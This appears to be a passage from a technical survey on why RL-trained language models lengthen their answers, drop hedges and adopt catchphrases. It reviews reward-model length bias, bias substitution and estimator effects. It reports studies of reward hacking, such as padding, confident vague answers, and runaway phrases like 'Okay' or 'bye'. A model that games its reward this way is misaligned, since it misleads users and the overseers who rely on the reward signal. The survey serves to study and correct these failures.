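| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Pairs in which people or upvotes favor the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

(For RLCD, the fourth row refers to the synthetic preferences.)

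To get the third row, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. The rest of the gain came from answers moving into longer bins. The WebGPT figure depends on few comparisons, because answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths stayed closer together and the within-bin share was 15.1%. On Stack, answers were already close to the length limit, so making them longer could add little reward. The measure also can't separate filler from useful detail, since a longer answer may contain more information.

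A second experiment replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. OpenAI models acting as simulated annotators then compared the resulting answers with the starting model's.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, learned reward | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118 tokens) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
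| Longest of eight answers, no PPO | 48% (141 tokens) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Length-only PPO, whose reward ignores content, reproduced nearly all of the improvement. On WebGPT it used about half as many tokens as PPO with the learned reward, so the extra text under the learned reward seems to have added little that the annotators valued. But length alone doesn't explain the win rates, because picking the longest of eight answers gave longer text than length-only PPO on WebGPT and RLCD, and lower win rates. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages repetitive padding, so the model reaches the target length by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, length-only PPO produced even longer answers on those two datasets and won only 53% and 51% of comparisons.

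### Which interventions shortened the answers

Singhal and colleagues then tried to stop the growth, first by changing PPO. They tripled the KL penalty, subtracted a length penalty from the reward, dropped long answers from the batch, or rescaled rewards by their running mean and standard deviation. On WebGPT, all but the length penalty reduced the average answer length to between 120 and 128 tokens. Answers still ended up longer than before training in every successful run, and the reward was always lower than under ordinary PPO. The length penalty and dropping long answers each kept the reward from rising on two of the three datasets.

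These runs provide limited evidence about the estimator because none of them keeps the objective fixed while replacing PPO's method of estimating the gradient. The KL and length penalties change what PPO maximizes, and rescaling the reward changes the reward's weight relative to the KL penalty.

Changing the preference data had the most striking effect. For the Stack reward model, Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until, at each length difference, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. PPO with the new reward model produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with 257 with the original reward model and 203 at the start of training. Since PPO was unchanged, changing the reward was enough to make answers get shorter during training instead of longer. The annotators preferred these shorter answers to ordinary PPO's 57% of the time, so the loss of length did not reduce quality.

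Balancing did not work on every dataset. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. Another method added pairs that ranked a poor answer to the prompt above a good answer to a different prompt. It lowered the correlation on all three datasets without reducing accuracy, but answers became shorter only on WebGPT (139 tokens) and grew to 112 tokens on RLCD.

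The imbalance toward longer answers in the preference data is much milder than the resulting correlation between length and reward. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs through reward-model training. The reward models were unsure about most pairs, and their confident predictions mostly favored the longer answer, even when that was wrong. A minority of easy, length-biased pairs may therefore determine much of what a reward model learns.

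### Removing length bias from reward models

Later methods try to remove this bias without discarding data. A simple linear length penalty assumes that each additional token raises the reward by the same amount. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai et al., 2025) found instead that reward rose steeply with length for short answers, flattened for longer ones and sometimes fell slightly for the longest. A linear penalty strong enough to correct the bias in short answers would therefore penalize long ones too much.

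Their method trains an ordinary reward model, then a small network that predicts its scores from length alone. The last stage alternates between updating the small network to track the length curve and training the reward model to fit the preferences while keeping its scores as uncorrelated as possible with that curve. On dialogue data in which the preferred answer was longer in 58% of test pairs, the new reward model was less accurate on those pairs, more accurate on the others and slightly less accurate overall. Zhao and colleagues argue that accuracy fell because the model gave up length as a shortcut, since ranking by length alone would get all of those pairs right. They tested the reward model by using it to select the best of eight answers and to relabel preference pairs, but not with PPO or GRPO.

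Some of the lost accuracy could be a real loss, because people sometimes want more detail. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues argue that earlier methods lowered accuracy by ignoring the legitimate influence of length on preferences. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* describes training the reward model to distinguish a preference about content from a requirement about length.

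Causal methods try to make the same distinction. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, generate pairs designed to vary content and verbosity separately, and report less biased rewards and more concise answers. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into a part that should determine the reward and a part that should not. This made predicted rewards less sensitive to length, including on mathematical reasoning. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a causal penalty to reward-model training. With PPO, its reward models gave better results over a range of settings than an ordinary reward model combined with a length penalty.

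This evidence supports the view that the reward is a major cause of longer answers in preference training. However, these methods are designed to identify causal effects but don't guarantee that they do, because a rewrite meant to change only verbosity may also change how clear or confident an answer is.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, study what happens to the other features. They use the name for cases in which correcting one bias moves the model toward another without improving the true reward. Their starting point is the policy that maximizes reward minus β times the KL penalty:

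π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( R(x, y) / β )

Here π_ref is the starting model. If features of an answer tend to occur together in that model, rewarding one also changes the others.

For example, suppose length and confidence follow a normal distribution with unit variances and a correlation of −0.5, so longer answers tend to be less confident. The reward adds 1 per unit of length and 0.5 per unit of confidence, and β is 1. The average of each feature then shifts by its own coefficient minus half the other feature's coefficient. Length rises by 0.75, and confidence doesn't change because the two effects on it cancel. Without the length term, length falls by 0.25 and confidence rises by 0.5. Removing the length term stops answers from growing longer, but it also removes the effect that had offset the reward's bias toward confidence.

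Lamparth and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and a learned reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and used four random seeds for each penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
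| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered in free text | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions and the rate at which the model gave in to users stayed the same. GRPO without a length penalty did not change confidence or TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. A redirected bias may not explain all of the lost accuracy, because a model penalized for length may also leave out reasoning that would have helped.

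The usual tests can miss such failures because they score a fixed set of answers, whereas training moves the model to new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting models with identical test data, rewards and corrections. After training, the correction succeeds cleanly in one model, succeeds but shifts another bias in the second, replaces the bias with another in the third, and lowers the true reward in the fourth. No score computed from the test data can distinguish these outcomes, even if it includes the true reward of every test answer, but measuring the true reward and the other biases on the trained models' answers does. None of 30 published works on correcting biases reported everything needed for this.

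They also retested a published calibration method for removing the correlation between reward and length. With all prompts pooled, it reduced the average size of the correlation across five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037 on one benchmark. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five models ended up favoring shorter answers, and three of those four had a stronger length preference than before calibration. GRPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE compare answers to the same prompt, so their updates depend on the correlation within prompts, and a pooled correlation near zero does little to prevent length bias in those updates.

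### Checkable answers with a learned reward

Training on mathematics problems with known solutions usually requires no reward model, so it avoids the reward model's preference for length. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reintroduced a learned reward. They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with PPO and a correctness checker, froze the critic, and then used its prediction at the end of an answer as the only reward for further training.

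This critic scored short answers higher. Part of the difference is justified, because long answers were more often wrong. But even among answers to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic gave longer ones lower scores (a correlation of −0.43). To remove only the unjustified part, Li and colleagues measured how the score changed with length separately for right and wrong answers, averaged the two curves, and subtracted that average from the score.

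They then applied this correction at different strengths. Debiasing strength is the spread of the correction within a group of eight answers, as a percentage of the score gap between right and wrong answers. The starting model scored 21.2% on AIME 2026.

| Debiasing strength | Training steps | Change in length | Best AIME score | Final AIME score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
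| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

All four runs used the same estimator, and its settings (λ = 1 and one update per batch) ruled out bias from critic errors and from clipping. Changing the reward alone therefore took the model from much shorter answers to much longer ones. The runs with stronger debiasing also lasted longer, so the percentages don't show exactly how much length depends on the strength of debiasing, but the extra steps can't explain why answers grew instead of shrinking.

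The longest answers were more repetitive but not better reasoned. In the run with 56% debiasing, the number of times an answer stated its own result rose from 1.8 to 67.9. Across checkpoints, this repetition correlated with accuracy at −0.87, compared with −0.51 for length. The run with 16% debiasing showed no such increase in repetition.

Li and colleagues also replaced PPO's advantages with group-relative ones at a strength of 56%. Answers grew by 33.4%, almost the same as under PPO. The token limit makes this match less informative. Answers started at about 3,800 tokens and the limit was 5,120, so growth could hardly exceed 34%, and by the end 97% of answers in both runs reached the limit. The comparison still shows that the reward lengthened answers under both estimators. More than 90% of answers hit the limit from step 150 with group-relative advantages and from step 231 with PPO, so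 the choice of estimator affected how quickly answers grew.

Converting the length-corrected score to pass or fail stopped most of the drift in length. Once an answer passed, a higher score did not increase the reward. In three runs of more than 300 steps, length stayed within 13% of its starting value. The length correction was still necessary, because a pass mark on the raw score shortened answers by 20% in 100 steps. PPO with the correctness checker kept length flat under the same token limit.

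### Ring-Zero and answers to solved questions

In ordinary training on checkable answers, the reward depends on correctness and perhaps format, yet answers often grow longer. *Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model with a trillion weights from its base version, and compares methods on a smaller model with 104 billion weights.

With the same reward, summing the loss over all tokens made answers much longer, while dividing each answer's loss by its length kept their length steady. Tang and colleagues conclude that the summed loss gives long answers too much credit. The result is evidence that the weighting affects length, but it doesn't show which weighting is biased. Weighting tokens equally follows the true gradient, so answers may have grown because longer ones earned more reward, and dividing by length may have suppressed that growth.

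The result also appears to contradict the comparison by Liu and colleagues, in which answers kept getting longer under GRPO, which divides by length, while Dr. GRPO restrained their growth. Both results are possible, depending on which answer lengths succeed. With equal token weights, the push on length depends mostly on how well the longest answers do, because they have the most tokens, whereas with division by length it depends mostly on how well the shortest do. Suppose a batch has equal numbers of answers with 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens, and a single logit controls stopping. The table gives the average push toward longer answers, with the average reward as the baseline and the length-divided weights rescaled to average 1.

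| Success rate at 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens | Equal token weights | Divided by length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, 40%, 60% | +0.057 | +0.014 |
| 40%, 70%, 40% | −0.043 | +0.043 |

In the first row, the longest answers do best, and equal weights lengthen answers four times as fast as division by length does, as in Ring-Zero. In the second row, very short and very long answers both fail. Equal weights then shorten answers and division by length lengthens them, which is closer to what Liu and colleagues saw. Neither study reports success rates by length in enough detail to confirm this explanation.

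Tang and colleagues also found that answers kept getting longer on questions the model already answered correctly on its first attempt. They call this length inertia and attribute it to the summed loss, but there are other possible reasons. A question whose answers all earn the same reward contributes nothing to the policy gradient, so any growth on it must come from habits the model learned on other questions, where length may have helped. As the model improves, harder questions, which need longer answers, can also join the set it answers correctly.

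Raising the token limit from 16,000 to 32,000 nearly doubled average answer length but barely improved the reward. A token limit acts like a penalty on length because an answer that is cut off before giving its result fails. The higher limit removed that penalty for answers between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens long.

In the other comparison, a loose format rule gave credit even if the model kept writing after its final answer. Length rose quickly while the reward stayed level, and the extra text was garbage. The runaway growth stopped when Tang and colleagues changed the reward to require that the answer end properly. The loose rule had neither penalized nor rewarded the garbage, so an unbiased update would not, on average, have pushed the model toward it. Random drift, clipping or the shared habit of continuing could each have started the growth, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

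### Do longer answers earn their length?

If answers grow because longer reasoning works better, rewarding brevity should reduce accuracy. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, 2025) added a bonus for shorter answers on problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model usually solved, and otherwise kept GRPO the same. Average length on four mathematics benchmarks fell by 25.8%, from 6,057 to 4,492 tokens, compared with 5.6% in a control run with the same 8,192-token limit but no bonus. They report that accuracy stayed close to its original level. Under a tighter limit of 4,096 tokens, the bonus lowered average accuracy from 62.6% to 60.8%, so some of the text it removed was useful.

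*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota, 2026) tested several length penalties at different strengths on three models. Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with answers of about 6,600 tokens. With no penalty, its answers exceeded 12,000 tokens and it scored 19.5%. On the harder AIME 2025, its accuracy rose with length over the whole range, from 13.3% to 21.5%. Longer answers can therefore be useful on one set of problems and wasteful on another within the same training run.

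Nohara and colleagues sampled many answers to each problem and found that longer reasoning had two opposing effects. The most common result was correct more often as answers got longer, even where average accuracy had stopped rising. But a larger share of individual answers departed from that result. For a model that gives only one answer, this greater spread eventually outweighed the improvement in the most common result.

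They also compared estimators under the same correctness reward. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, GRPO's division by answer length made training unstable, and wrong answers became much longer than right ones. Averaging over all tokens avoided this. On a model that had already learned to write long reasoning from another model's answers, training was stable under both rules. Nohara and colleagues point to the spread of answer lengths as the reason, since the weights become more unequal as lengths vary more. For answers to the same prompt, the standard deviation of length was 110% of the mean in the first model and 45% in the second.

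They also tested a published method for shortening answers, which samples 16 answers and trains on the shortest eight. In their test, it made answers longer than ordinary training did. They suggest this happened because the method also discards long wrong answers, whose negative advantages would have discouraged length. This fits the derivation, since the filter removes a push toward stopping without changing the reward.

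Reusing a batch for several updates also affected length and accuracy. Answers got shorter and accuracy fell when answers to 512 prompts were generated at once and split into updates of 32 prompts each. With 64 prompts per round of generation and a single update on all of them, answers grew and accuracy held steady. The reward was the same in both set-ups, so the reversal came from the training procedure. It did not necessarily come from a bias in the update formula, because the first set-up also increased the mismatch between the probabilities computed by the program that generated text and those computed by the program that trained the model.

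### Comparing the sizes of the effects

The table lists the comparisons that come closest to isolating a single change. Each difference is between two trained models unless otherwise noted. Token limits, models and training times vary across rows, so only large gaps between rows are informative.

| Study | What changed | Difference in length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Preference training** | | |
| Singhal and colleagues, Stack | Reward: balanced preference data | −42% |
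| Singhal and colleagues, WebGPT | Reward: added pairs from other prompts | −40% |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Reward: length penalty | −17% |
| Yin and colleagues | Estimator: segment rewards divided evenly, not paid once | −15% |
| **Checkable answers** | | |
| Li and colleagues | Reward: debiasing from 0% to 56% | about twice as long |
| Nohara and colleagues, AIME 2024 | Reward: length penalty | about −45% |
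| Mu and colleagues | Reward: brevity bonus, compared with the control | −21% |
| Li and colleagues | Estimator: group-relative, not PPO | none, but both at the limit |
| Tang and colleagues | Estimator: loss summed, not divided by length | growth instead of flat length |

In preference training, the reward has a larger measured effect on answer length than the estimator, and only balancing the data made answers shorter than they were originally. Fewer experiments have tested the estimator directly in this setting, and the difference Yin and colleagues found may have come from the critic.

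For checkable answers, it is less clear whether the reward or the estimator matters more. Deliberate changes to the reward can double or halve answer length, but they don't establish what caused growth under a plain correctness reward. With that reward, the choice of loss weights determined whether answers grew at all in Ring-Zero, and a badly initialized critic made answer length collapse in the PPO experiments by Yuan and colleagues. A correctness reward can also legitimately favor longer answers on hard problems, and the estimator then determines how strongly the model responds.

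## Filler, hedging and self-checking phrases

An answer that grows by 50 tokens may have gained a useful calculation, a warning that it could be wrong, or an offer of further help, and its total length doesn't show which. A phrase can become more common during training because it raises the reward, because it appears in the same answers as something else that does, or because it makes answers longer and the estimator is biased toward length.

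### An example with a hedge and a filler clause

Suppose a model answers a question about Australia with "I think the capital, as many people know, is Canberra." "I think" is a hedge, "as many people know" is filler, and "Canberra" determines whether the answer is right. The model includes the hedge half the time, the filler half the time, and the right city half the time. Each choice has its own logit, and no choice affects the others. The table gives the push toward each choice, counting every word as one token.

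| Situation | "I think" | "as many people know" | "Canberra" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average, reward of 1 for the right city | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Average, reward model also subtracts 0.2 for the hedge and adds 0.1 for the filler | −0.05 | +0.025 | +0.25 |
| This one answer, baseline 1/2 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Average, reward of 1 for the right city, spread evenly | 0 | +0.032 | +0.040 |

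In a single correct answer, the hedge and the filler get as much credit as the city name that makes it correct. Over many answers, the updates to these words that are unrelated to correctness average to zero.

With even spreading and return-to-go, the average push toward filler is four fifths as large as the push toward the right city, because starting the clause adds four tokens whose shares of the reward are still to come. The opening hedge gets no average push, since the first token gets credit for the whole reward however long the answer is. Dividing the loss by length has no average effect on either phrase here, because the model chooses both before it names the city. This division would introduce a length bias only if the filler came after the city.

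A hedge can also change what follows it. Suppose the model names Canberra 40% of the time after "I think" and 60% of the time otherwise. A reward for correctness alone then pushes the hedge down by 0.05, as much as an explicit penalty of 0.2 would. The hedge lowers the expected reward, so this push is not bias. A hedge added after the city ("Canberra, I think") can't change whether the city is right, so an unbiased update gives it no average push, even if the model hedges mostly when it is wrong.

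### How reward models and judges score hedges

Reward models tend to penalize explicit hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used an open-source reward model to score openings such as "I think it's" as answers to questions about capital cities. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. In the four preference datasets used to train this reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly rarer in the preferred texts, so the annotators seem to have disliked hedging rather than liked confidence.

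In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found a bias against hedging in five reward models, most of them near the top of current rankings. The researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of answers to factual and mathematical questions. Every reward model preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with the hedge. When only the right answer had the hedge, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias with numerical confidence scores. The reward models it tested preferred a high score to a low one on the same answer, whether people had originally chosen or rejected that answer.

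This bias was fairly easy to reduce. Fein and colleagues compared the reward models' internal activations on hedged and direct answers, took the average difference, and removed that direction from the activations. Afterwards, each reward model preferred direct answers on questions where it could identify the right answer, and hedged answers where it couldn't. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. They did not train a language model on the corrected rewards.

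AI judges, which trainers also use as a source of reward, can be just as harsh on hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave judges a question, a reference answer and an answer to mark as right or wrong. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's right answers in plain form, 90.1% with an expression of certainty and only 47.8% with a hedge. The larger Llama-3-70B accepted 94.8% of the plain answers and 91.8% of the hedged ones. Human judges marked answers by correctness, regardless of wording. This is consistent with the annotators' dislike of hedges, since marking an answer right or wrong is a different task from choosing the better of two texts.

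### Vague answers can score well

Vagueness gives the opposite result. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used GPT-4o to rewrite answers to 100 questions so that they made many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. GPT-4o then rewrote those answers to remove the vagueness, so that both versions would contain any side effects of rewriting. Three people compared each pair. Four reward models scored the vague version higher more often than people preferred it, and their rankings differed from the human majority's on more than half of the pairs. Commercial models used as judges also favored vagueness more than people did.

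These findings are compatible because an answer can be vague without containing a hedge. "Exercise supports health" is vague but sounds certain. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators penalize vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong. A language model trained on such rewards could therefore learn to drop its hedges and make broader claims, so that its answers sound confident but commit it to less. The experiments cover only the reward models, so this remains a prediction.

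The same study comes close to testing filler directly. When GPT-4o lengthened answers with redundant phrases, preference models chose the padded version 60.1% of the time. Additional training data helped particularly with vagueness, where the reward models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points after training on pairs whose rejected answer was a deliberately vague rewrite.

Reward models can also learn to favor hedges if the preferred answers in their training data contain more of them. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained a reward model on pairs in which the preferred answer was the politer one, and the preferred answers also contained 37% more hedges. The model still preferred harmful answers in 9.5% of test pairs. The paper suggests that hedging may be why, since the harmful answers in the test contained more hedges.

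### What preference training does to hedging

*Relying on the Unreliable* also compared language models at different stages of training. The base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 wrote more hedges than expressions of certainty, and the versions trained with human feedback did the reverse. A GPT-3 version fine-tuned only on example answers behaved like the base model. This suggests that reinforcement learning caused the shift, although the versions may also have differed in other ways.

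Such a shift matters because readers take unhedged statements as confident. In the same study, people relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements with "I'm certain". They relied on hedged statements only about 10% of the time.

Training on a learned reward doesn't always make a model more confident. In Lamparth and colleagues' GRPO experiments on reward bias substitution, stated confidence rose only when they added a length penalty. A reward model that scores hedged answers lower can have little effect if the language model rarely hedges, because a group of answers without hedges contains no difference in hedging for the update to reinforce.

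### Catchphrases

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) provides the cleanest test of rewarding a specific phrase. It trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on a reward model's scores, and one version reasoned in writing before answering. It added a bonus of half a standard deviation of the reward to any answer containing "absolutely".

| Training step | Answers with "absolutely", no reasoning | With reasoning |
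| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 40 | 3% | 15% |
| 70 | 19% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 96% |

The policy gradient predicts this slow start and rapid rise. For a single choice with probability p, a bonus B pushes the logit by B · p(1−p) on average. The push at p = 3% is about a ninth of the push at 50%. This formula doesn't explain why the reasoning model started lower but learned the word sooner.

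Phrases also spread without a deliberate bonus. In the same study, ordinary training increased the share of answers ending with an offer or question meant to keep the user engaged. The increase was 18 percentage points without reasoning and 23 with it. The share containing self-praise, such as calling the answer "comprehensive", rose by 11 and 22 points, respectively. Answers also grew by nearly 170 words, so the phrases may have been rewarded themselves or may have appeared alongside other added text that was rewarded.

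*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) traced the spread of "bye" to a reward model that predicted whether a user would react to a message with a heart. Users often give hearts at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model learned this correlation, and training reinforced "bye" as if users preferred it. The share of messages with "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most heavily optimized model, which sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily. That model also asked about half as many follow-up questions, whereas the other study found engagement-seeking endings, so which closing phrase spreads depends on the reward.

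In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tracked several phrases over 200 steps of training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, using groups of 16 answers and the group average as the baseline. On clinical counseling, with a reward model based on psychologists' preferences, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost zero to about 60%. The reward kept rising while the score on a separate counseling benchmark fell from a peak of 3.69 to 3.37. On creative writing, almost every story came to contain the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

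In their remedy, a second language model looks for repeated habits during training, and a judge subtracts 0.5 from an answer's reward for each habit it finds. "Okay" spread just as fast as before until a penalty explicitly covered it, which then reduced its use. This shows that the reward can control the phrase, but not that it caused the spread, since a large enough penalty would suppress a phrase that had spread for any reason. The penalty also works only when answers in the group differ in whether they use the phrase. If all 16 begin with "Okay", the penalty cancels out of the update.

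On creative writing prompts, the share of reasoning traces that named the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model scored only the finished story. Naming the forum may have led to better-scoring stories, or it may have spread because it appeared in the same samples as rewarded stories. It may also have spread because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answers. Baldo and colleagues suggest that patterns rewarded in answers can transfer to the reasoning, but their experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

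### Does writing "wait" help?

Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" look like filler but may change the text that follows. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before reinforcement learning turned it into DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Many people had taken such phrases in R1-Zero as a sign that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reflect. R1-Zero did use them more often, but answers that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

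Self-checking can appear harmful even when it helps, because a model may check more often on hard questions. Suppose a model answers equal numbers of hard and easy questions, and checks 80% of its answers to the hard ones and 20% of its answers to the easy ones. If checking raises the success rate from 20% to 30% on hard questions and from 90% to 95% on easy ones, checked answers are right 43% of the time and unchecked ones 76%. GRPO avoids this particular mistake of treating checking as harmful, since it compares answers to the same question.

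According to Zhang, a reliable test of a phrase's effect requires restoring the model to the same point in an answer and continuing from there, sometimes with the phrase and sometimes with an alternative. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of that effect, provided everything else about how the model continues stays the same. If something not in the text influenced whether the model used the phrase, finished answers alone may not show even whether the effect is positive or negative.

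*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* forced its reasoning model to continue with "Wait, let's re-analyze the plan" and a request for a better response whenever it stopped reasoning before 513 tokens. The score on WildBench, a test of conversation, rose from 38.1 to 42.7, and the average over all benchmarks rose from 42.1 to 43.2. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell slightly, from 61.7% to 60.5%. The model normally reasoned for about 260 tokens, so the intervention roughly doubled its reasoning. The extra reasoning may have caused the gain, regardless of the phrase used to prompt it.

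A reward can also remove these words. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a penalty that reduced the reward for correct answers in proportion to how many words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" they contained. Near the end of training, mathematics answers contained 0.6 of these words on average, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21, which implies that much of the difference came from answers being about 70% shorter. It is unclear from these counts whether the model stopped checking its work or still checked it without using these words.

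### Giving rare tokens less weight

Some researchers change how strongly training reinforces particular tokens. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note that unlikely tokens produce larger gradients. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on logic puzzles and divided the sampled tokens into four groups by probability. Updating only the tokens with a probability below 0.25 changed the model in nearly the same way as updating all of them. It also changed the probabilities of the most likely tokens more than updating those tokens directly did. After an update on all tokens, slightly fewer than half of the tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 0.75 became more likely.

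Two proposed remedies are Advantage Reweighting and Low-Probability Token Isolation (Lopti). Advantage Reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by α · π + (1 − α), where π is the token's probability and α is a setting between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a token with a probability of 5% gets a weight of 0.525, and one with 95% gets 0.975. Lopti updates the model first on tokens with a probability of up to 50% and then on the rest. If the first update moves a likely token the wrong way, that token's gradient is larger in the second update, which helps correct the error.

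On the logic puzzles with a three-billion-parameter model, Advantage Reweighting improved on GRPO by 35.9%, Lopti by 38.5%, and the two together by 46.2%. Yang and colleagues measured task performance, so the results don't show which phrases became more common.

Advantage Reweighting can bias the choice of phrase, because the weight depends on the token the model has just drawn. For a two-way choice with no effect on the reward, an advantage A gives an average push toward the first option of

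A · α · p(1−p) · (2p−1)

where p is that option's probability. If a model adds a filler phrase 80% of the time and α is 0.5, an advantage of +1/2 after a good start pushes the phrase up by 0.024. After a bad start, an advantage of −1/2 pushes it down by the same amount. The method would therefore make common filler more common in good answers, and a rare hedge rarer. As with the length divisor, these pushes cancel only on a logit shared by good and bad starts. Lopti leaves the advantages as they are, so it does not have this particular bias.

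Rare tokens can also matter because of what comes after them. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) studied training on old answers containing tokens that have become very unlikely under the current model. It compared removing only those tokens from the loss with removing the whole answer, and concluded that the tokens are not the main source of harm but mark where the model starts learning from a continuation it would hardly ever reach. Clipping individual tokens doesn't solve this, because later tokens can have ordinary probability ratios and still get large updates. Filler after such a point could keep gaining or losing probability even though the current model would rarely write the text that led to it.

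### How right and wrong answers cancel

In the experiment most directly relevant to variance reduction, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) sorted tokens by grammatical type and measured how a single GRPO step changed each sampled token's probability (*The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL*). For nearly half of the tokens, the probability moved opposite to the token's advantage. The proportion of tokens that became more likely was similar in right and wrong answers.

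The reason is that an update to one token also affects others. Cheng and colleagues approximate the effect of one sampled token on another by multiplying the similarity of their contexts by a second factor. If both are the same word, with probabilities π₁ and π₂, that factor is

(1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)

Updating on one token affects another token's probability most when both are copies of the same word and the model was unsure about it. A measure of this effect is 0.81 if both copies had a probability of 0.1, and 0.01 if both had 0.9. It is usually small for different words. In an experiment that left selected tokens out of an update, removing unlikely copies of the same word lowered a token's probability in 75% of cases, compared with about 50% when random tokens were removed.

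If "I think" appears equally often in right and wrong answers to a question, the updates that raise and lower its probability largely cancel. The remaining update comes from the covariance between the advantage and the phrase's presence, which in a small group may be due to chance.

Cheng and colleagues then trained on only correct answers. Punctuation, articles and other formatting words received most of the increase in probability. When they included wrong answers, more of the increase went to nouns, verbs and the conjunctions that connect steps of reasoning.

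This comparison is close to removing the baseline, because wrong answers with a reward of 0 contribute nothing to the update without one. A baseline doesn't change the direction of the average update, so the extra push on formatting words is mostly noise from individual samples.

But formatting words are not filler, since deleting articles and punctuation would damage most answers, and Cheng and colleagues did not count hedges. None of these experiments measured hedging or filler while keeping the reward fixed and changing only the method of variance reduction, so the effect of variance reduction on either is still unknown.

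Cheng and colleagues also estimated each token's value by sampling continuations. Tokens that GRPO made more likely had higher values than those it made less likely, in both right and wrong answers. The gap was widest at intermediate entropy, where the model was moderately unsure which token to write. Other researchers select tokens for training by their entropy because they think uncertain choices matter most. But high entropy is an imperfect guide, because a model can be as unsure whether to write "perhaps" or "maybe" as it is about which step of a proof to try next.

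## Tests that separate lower noise from misplaced credit

A better training curve doesn't show whether a new estimator reduced noise or moved credit to different tokens. Q-Prop's gains were attributed to variance reduction until Tucker and colleagues read its code and found that they came from implementation details that departed from the published method. A more direct check is to freeze the model, sample many answers, and compute the updates without applying them.

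### Adding more samples

The sample-size test averages the update over n answers and repeats this for larger n. The average's typical (root-mean-square) distance from the true gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/√n if the method is unbiased, but levels off at the size of the bias if it is biased. In the worked example, the correct average push on θ, the logit for filler, is zero, so the table gives this distance as the root-mean-square size of the averaged push.

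| Answers averaged | Final reward, baseline 1/2 | Even spreading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.079 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.008 | 0.051 |

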